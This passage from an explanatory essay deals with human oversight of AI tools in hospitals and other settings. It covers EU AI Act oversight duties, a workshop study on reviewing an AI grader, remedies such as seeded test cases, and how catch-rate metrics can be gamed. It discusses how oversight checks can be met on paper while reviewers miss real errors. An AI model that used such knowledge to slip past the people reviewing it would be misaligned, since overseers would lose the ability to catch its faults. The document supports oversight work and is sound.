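A reviewer can tick any of these items without looking, but an auditor can catch false answers to the factual ones. For example, she might report no new scanner in March when the hospital installed one on 4 March. The hospital also needs her least for the factual items, because equipment records list new scanners and software can often read the scanner model from the image file. The hospital should collect those answers automatically and report them to her. She may still notice some changes first, and Finlayson and colleagues specifically want clinicians to report new templates that the IT department may have missed.

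The items that require judgement are the ones most worth asking a person, but they work worst as tick-boxes. Suppose a departure begins in one month out of 50, and a reviewer who looks for it notices 40% of the time. If she looks and reports nothing, the chance that a departure began that month drops from 2% to about 1.2%. If she reports nothing without looking, it stays at 2%. She submits the same form in both cases, and it is usually correct either way.

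Some judgements also require knowledge that clinicians lack. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time when staff ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result. A ward that moved its routine blood tests from morning to evening could therefore badly disrupt a model's predictions. A nurse would know about the new schedule but would have no reason to connect it with the software.

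Finlayson and colleagues want a committee to go through the questions periodically, and clinicians to send in concerns as they arise. A hospital could easily spoil this by requiring a monthly declaration from clinicians, who would then have to submit one even when they had noticed nothing.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the people who oversee it to do five things:

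- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and "unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

The first duty comes closest to requiring people to notice a departure. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

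None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption doesn't account for changes in a model's operating conditions. A private clinic could use the same model for ten years while its patients, scanners and treatments all changed, and the model would stay exempt because its design had not changed.

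Organisations could meet much of Article 14 on paper without effective review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) translates the article into sample checklist items, including that the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust AI too much, that she has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. All three could be true even if the reviewer catches no errors. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read a warning about AI error still accepted about a third of the wrong advice.

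In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied on a system too much, an authority would often need to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. They also point out that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while some causes of automation bias lie in the workplace. A software company can describe the bias in its manual, but it can't stop a hospital from giving a radiologist 20 seconds per scan.

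Langer and colleagues contrast the checklist with an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers measure whether they catch its errors. Such tests need money and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them. But Article 14 opens by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which gives an authority good grounds to ask for evidence from such tests.

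How much the law requires will depend largely on technical standards, because it presumes that a system complies if the system meets an official European standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. According to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN, a draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Langer and colleagues warn that almost any oversight arrangement could pass as compliant until a final standard specifies how to demonstrate effectiveness.

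Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. If the second signs because the first did, they still catch only 60%. The file contains two signatures in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the second check was independent.

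### Designing the job

Reviewers also stop checking because the job is dull and its purpose unclear. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The participants then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

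Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish and that this saved no work. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One said that the layout of the answers had drawn her back into old grading habits.

Several groups responded by removing the buttons that invited a decision on every answer. Two replaced them with a single button to finish the whole task, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. A finish button replaces 82 decisions with one, but a reviewer can still click it without checking the answers. It also doesn't show which answers she looked at, so the software would need to log the ones she opened.

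Participants wanted to concentrate on the answers that seemed to need them, such as those with zero or full marks, borderline fails or low AI confidence. That would make the work more interesting, but reviewers who choose cases this way will miss a model that is wrong with high confidence on ordinary answers. Their sense of purpose also affected which errors they looked for. One participant found it satisfying to rescue students the AI had marked too harshly, but felt it was somehow wrong to keep taking marks away. A team that felt the same could easily overlook a model that had become too generous. One solution is to let reviewers choose most of their cases and add a random sample that they must check in full.

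The workshops show how 12 people experienced one short task. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so the study does not show whether the new interfaces would improve detection. Participants also wanted clear responsibilities, information about the AI's weaknesses, feedback on the effect of their corrections, and contact with other reviewers. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for strange student answers. A similar board for odd model outputs could be useful in a hospital, because five people might post the same oddity in one week and realise that it was not a coincidence.

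### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including forced pauses for thought, breaks, rotation and seeded cases. They draw on earlier research but do not test the remedies on people who oversee AI agents. Most of the evidence on departures from validated conditions is indirect.

A reviewer can't answer an open question, such as "What was the least convincing output today, and why?", with a tick. But a question can be too open. In the heart-sound experiment, far fewer people mentioned the tool's decline unprompted than when the researchers asked about changes. The Dallas crash suggests that it is more useful to ask for something specific whose right answer varies, such as "Which scanner took this image?" or "How many of the last 20 outputs did you correct?" Software can check the replies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what evidence would change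 the reviewer's mind, which is a good question unless the reviewer pastes in the same answer each time.

Reviewers' caseloads need a limit, because nobody can read a scan properly in 15 seconds. The benefit depends on what happens to the cases over the limit. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong. A reviewer who skims 300 and catches 20% of the errors finds three. If she reads 100 properly and catches 60%, she also finds three, and the other 200 are released unread. To catch more errors, the hospital has to hire more reviewers or find out which cases carry the most risk. Even if it does neither, with a limit it would at least know that those 200 outputs had not been reviewed.

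**Giving reviewers feedback on every flag** takes little effort because flags are few, and it addresses the complaint that flagging brings them nothing but extra work. It should also teach them which of their suspicions are sound while avoiding constant confirmation that nothing was wrong, which made people in visual-search experiments more reluctant to report a target. But reviewers who hear only about their flags learn nothing about the faults they missed, so they also need feedback on some seeded cases or audited acceptances. Replies to mistaken flags should be polite, or reviewers will send fewer.

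Two arguments support rotating reviewers. Breaks restored attention in Mackworth's clock experiments, which favours switching tasks within a day. People also correct a wrong assessment more easily when someone with a fresh view joins them, which favours bringing in an outsider every few months. But newcomers don't know what the model's normal output looks like, so they may miss a gradual change that a regular reviewer would notice. Adding a newcomer to the team is therefore better than replacing everyone at once.

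Reviewers who can't stop the model have little reason to check whether it should be stopped. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. But letting every reviewer stop the model across the whole hospital would be disruptive. If each of 20 reviewers wrongly stopped it once a year, the hospital would lose it every two and a half working weeks. A reasonable compromise is to let any reviewer suspend it for one scanner or clinic, and require a named person to investigate within a day.

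Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who checks an output should not gain from approving it. This may matter more than any change to the interface. A reviewer whose manager judges her on cases per hour hurts her own rating each time she stops to think, however well the hospital has worded its questions.

### When the catch rate becomes the target

The most direct remedy is to publish the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch instead of the number of reviews they complete. The catch rate at least measures what people want from review, whereas a hospital that reports "100% of outputs reviewed" may have reviewers who catch 10% of seeded faults or 90%.

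It can also go wrong because, as Goodhart's law predicts, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Reviewers can flag more of everything, and managers can choose easier seeds. Neither has to cheat. A manager under pressure, for example, may sincerely come to think the harder seeds were unfair.

Reviewers' attention can also shift toward the kinds of departure that testers foresaw. In the earlier example, these made up 70% of departures, and reviewers caught 60% of them but only 45% of all departures. Suppose that after a year of pressure they catch 75% of the foreseen kinds, but only 2% of the rest (down from 10%) because they have stopped looking for anything else. The published rate has risen by 15 percentage points and the true rate by about 8, but reviewers now miss nearly all the departures that nobody foresaw, and the test can't detect this.

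Mitchell and colleagues see similar risks in monitoring reviewers' behaviour, for example by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Such monitoring could reveal that a team has stopped reading cases, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge individuals. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave each case open for longer without reading it.

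Because of these problems, someone outside the department should design the seeds and change them often, so that the people the test reflects on don't set it. Managers should see only team results. Individual results should go to the reviewer and her trainer, once she has seen enough seeds for the score to be meaningful. Whoever publishes the catch rate should include the false-alarm rate, the number of seeds, and a list of real departures that reviewers missed. The list is the hardest of these to improve by adjusting the test, because nobody chose the cases on it.
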